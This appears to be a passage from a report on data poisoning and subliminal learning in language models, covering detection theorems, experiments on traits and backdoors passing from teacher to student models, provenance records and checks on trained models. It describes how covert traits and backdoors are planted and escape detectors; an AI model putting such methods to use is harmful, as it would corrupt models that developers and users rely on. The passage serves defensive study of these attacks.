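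A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose that every possible picture is equally likely in clean data, and that the attacker draws pictures from a secret list containing one in every thousand of them. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999, but a detector without the list cannot tell them apart until some picture appears twice, which takes roughly as many samples as the square root of the list's length.

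This case also shows how little we can infer about ordinary attacks from the theorem. Photographs are nothing like random pixels, and a model trained on a random list of pictures would probably not learn a useful backdoor. The theorem requires poisoned data to differ from clean data, but not to change what the model does. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in specific situations, and reject only the idea of a detector that works without assumptions about the attacker or the data.

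They also prove that detection is possible when there are few possible examples. A detector with error rate α exists if

α > 2|X| exp( −2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|² )

For a form with ten possible combinations of answers, with 10% of the data poisoned and β = 0.5, about 106,000 completed forms would be enough for an error rate of 10%. Another theorem covers problems where a detector can learn from clean examples alone to recognise data from a different distribution. With enough clean examples, such a detector does almost as well as one that knows the attack. A trusted set can therefore be very useful, but only for such problems.

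### The claim that effective poison can be detected

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* seems to contradict these results. Its theorem covers attacks that change existing examples so that a trigger produces a chosen label, and its test needs a version of the dataset that is known to be clean. Call the clean dataset D and the suspect one P. A model trained on each gives a score p(x, y) for how well label y fits input x, equal to the share of reference examples that fit no better. The attack is effective at level r for an input x with the trigger if

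- under D, the attacker's label scores below r and below the true label;
- under P, the attacker's label scores above r and no other label does.

Suppose that r is 0.05 and the input is a complaint about a sauna:

| Label | Score under old reviews (D) | Score under new reviews (P) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Negative | 0.60 | 0.03 |

No label scores above 0.05 under both datasets, so the test flags the complaint. For two clean, independent datasets whose examples could come in any order, the probability that a labelled example scores above a threshold ε under both is at least (1 − ε)², or 90.25% when ε is 0.05. The theorem states that if P is effectively poisoned relative to D, then

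Pr( score under D > ε and score under P > ε ) < (1 − ε)²

The paper proves that the two sets of acceptable labels do not overlap for each input on which the attack is effective. It does not separately prove the step from single inputs to the whole dataset. That step matters because an attack on one image would hardly change a probability averaged over all inputs.

In the experiments, the attacker added a small patch to images and changed their labels. The test then had to classify 500 new images with the patch and 500 without. These results, in per cent, use a threshold of 0.05:

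| Data and poison rate | Attack success | Poisoned inputs missed | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.002% | 69.0 | 48.0 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01% | 97.6 | 6.4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 100 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Traffic signs, 0.002% | 1.5 | 99.7 | 0.2 |
| Traffic signs, 0.01% | 87.8 | 27.5 | 0.2 |
| Traffic signs, 1% | 99.98 | 1.7 | 0 |

Detection improves with the attack's success rate, as the theory predicts. But an attack that worked 69% of the time escaped the test on nearly half the images, because the paper's definition of "effective" is stricter than ordinary success. Against Witches' Brew, which succeeded in 35 of 100 trials, the test missed 9% of attacks and had a false positive rate of 3%.

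The clean reference in these experiments was the same dataset before poisoning. A developer who had that dataset would hardly need the test, since comparing hashes would reveal every altered image. According to the paper, nobody knows how little clean data would be enough.

The theorem is compatible with the negative results because it makes stronger assumptions. The sauna reviews are ambiguous by themselves, but comparison with a clean reference shows that the model's answers have changed. It does not show why, since a popular new sauna could have the same effect as an attack. Pichler and colleagues' detector also has access to the clean distribution, but it has to find attacks that may have no effect on the model. The conformal test covers only attacks with a strong effect, and in the experiments it received inputs that already contained the trigger, so detection would be harder for a developer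 who has never encountered the trigger.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output seems to have nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
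2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a "student" model on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat". Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and an open Qwen model, and with numbers, code and written reasoning. The trait need not be a preference. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters. The paper also reports that backdoors can pass between models this way.

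Subliminal learning is much stronger when teacher and student begin as the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes Cloud and colleagues' theory that, under suitable conditions, training such a student on the teacher's outputs moves its parameters toward the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points, which suggested that a shared start might be necessary.

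Tang and colleagues tested this with small models, mostly of 160 million parameters. They measured how much more likely each student was to name the teacher's favourite animal than a control student trained on an unbiased model's numbers:

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
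| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point therefore makes a large difference, though it is not strictly necessary, at least in small models. The letter-counting skill did not pass to a model from another family. That student scored 9.5% and its control scored 9.3%, although direct training could raise the student's score to 80.9%.

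Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that changes its behaviour. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity along such a direction. This slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates, and the student learns a similar shift because that helps it predict them. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it generated the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. This also explains why a student built on a different model from the teacher learns less, since the same direction can represent something else in another model.

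Nief and colleagues instead call the effect an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the model. In their tests, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues found it when training all the parameters of a small Pythia model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. They also generated random numbers that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. Training on these preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Unusual number frequencies might therefore reveal some of these datasets, but a developer would need to know the teacher's normal frequencies, and the method would miss whatever else carries the trait.

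### Why the record should name the model

The clearest evidence that a dataset's content is not enough to judge its risk comes from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). It fine-tuned two students, a Qwen model and a Llama model, on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student in only a few per cent. A filter that examines only the data would give it the same score in both cases. The developer also needs to know whether the model that wrote the data shares an origin with the model that will be trained on it.

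In the Data Provenance Standards, the natural place for this information is the method field. Suppose Harbour buys 10,000 reviews written by a model. In PROV's vocabulary, the record could include:

```
synthetic reviews   wasGeneratedBy   generation
generation          used             writer model, version 3
generation          used             system prompt
writer model        wasDerivedFrom   base model
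```

The base model matters because two products with different names can be built on the same one. The system prompt, the standing instruction given to the model, matters because the teachers in many of these experiments were ordinary models that differed only in their prompt. If Harbour mixes these reviews with human ones, each example needs its own record, because a general statement that the dataset contains synthetic text, as a public summary might give, would not be enough.

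The record should also go back more than one step. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student became the teacher of the next, and a trait passed to the first student faded only slowly in later ones. Models that select data also matter. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes work in which a biased model only chose among existing examples. Harbour should therefore name any model it uses as a filter, including a language-model judge.

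With this record, a developer could avoid training on data from a model with the same base or, if that is impractical, test the result more carefully. Using a different base reduces the risk without removing it, because the covert poison that Draganov and colleagues designed passes between model families. The record's accuracy also depends on the supplier's honesty, because a buyer may be unable to tell from the numbers or reviews which model wrote them.

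### What checks on the trained model can add

Testing the trained model examines the data and the student model together, which a data filter cannot do. The simplest test is to ask the model questions, but the result depends on the questions and the setting. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. In one version of the experiment, the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Developers should therefore test with both the prompts used in training and those they expect in use. They should also test for traits other than the one they suspect, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick up related traits instead.

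Another check compares the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. With h for the activity on a prompt x, Blank and colleagues compute

v = average over prompts of [ h_after(x) − h_before(x) ]

The developer needs only the two models and some prompts, not the teacher. Adding v to the original model made it show the trait without any fine-tuning, so a developer could use v to reveal a change that ordinary questions might miss. Replacing the student's activity along v with the original model's removed more than half of the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits directly from the changes in the model's parameters, again without the training data. These research methods are promising, but the experiments used planted traits, and a developer would also need to know how often the methods raise false alarms on ordinary fine-tuned models.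 Pichler and colleagues make the same criticism of work on backdoor detectors, which researchers nearly always test only on models that contain a backdoor.

All these checks become less reliable if the developer did not train the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one but contains a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use. Even proof that the trainer followed the prescribed algorithm does not rule this out. The result applies to someone who controls the training itself, which a person who only posts fake reviews does not. A company that downloads a finished model therefore cannot rely on a clean test result instead of knowing who trained it.
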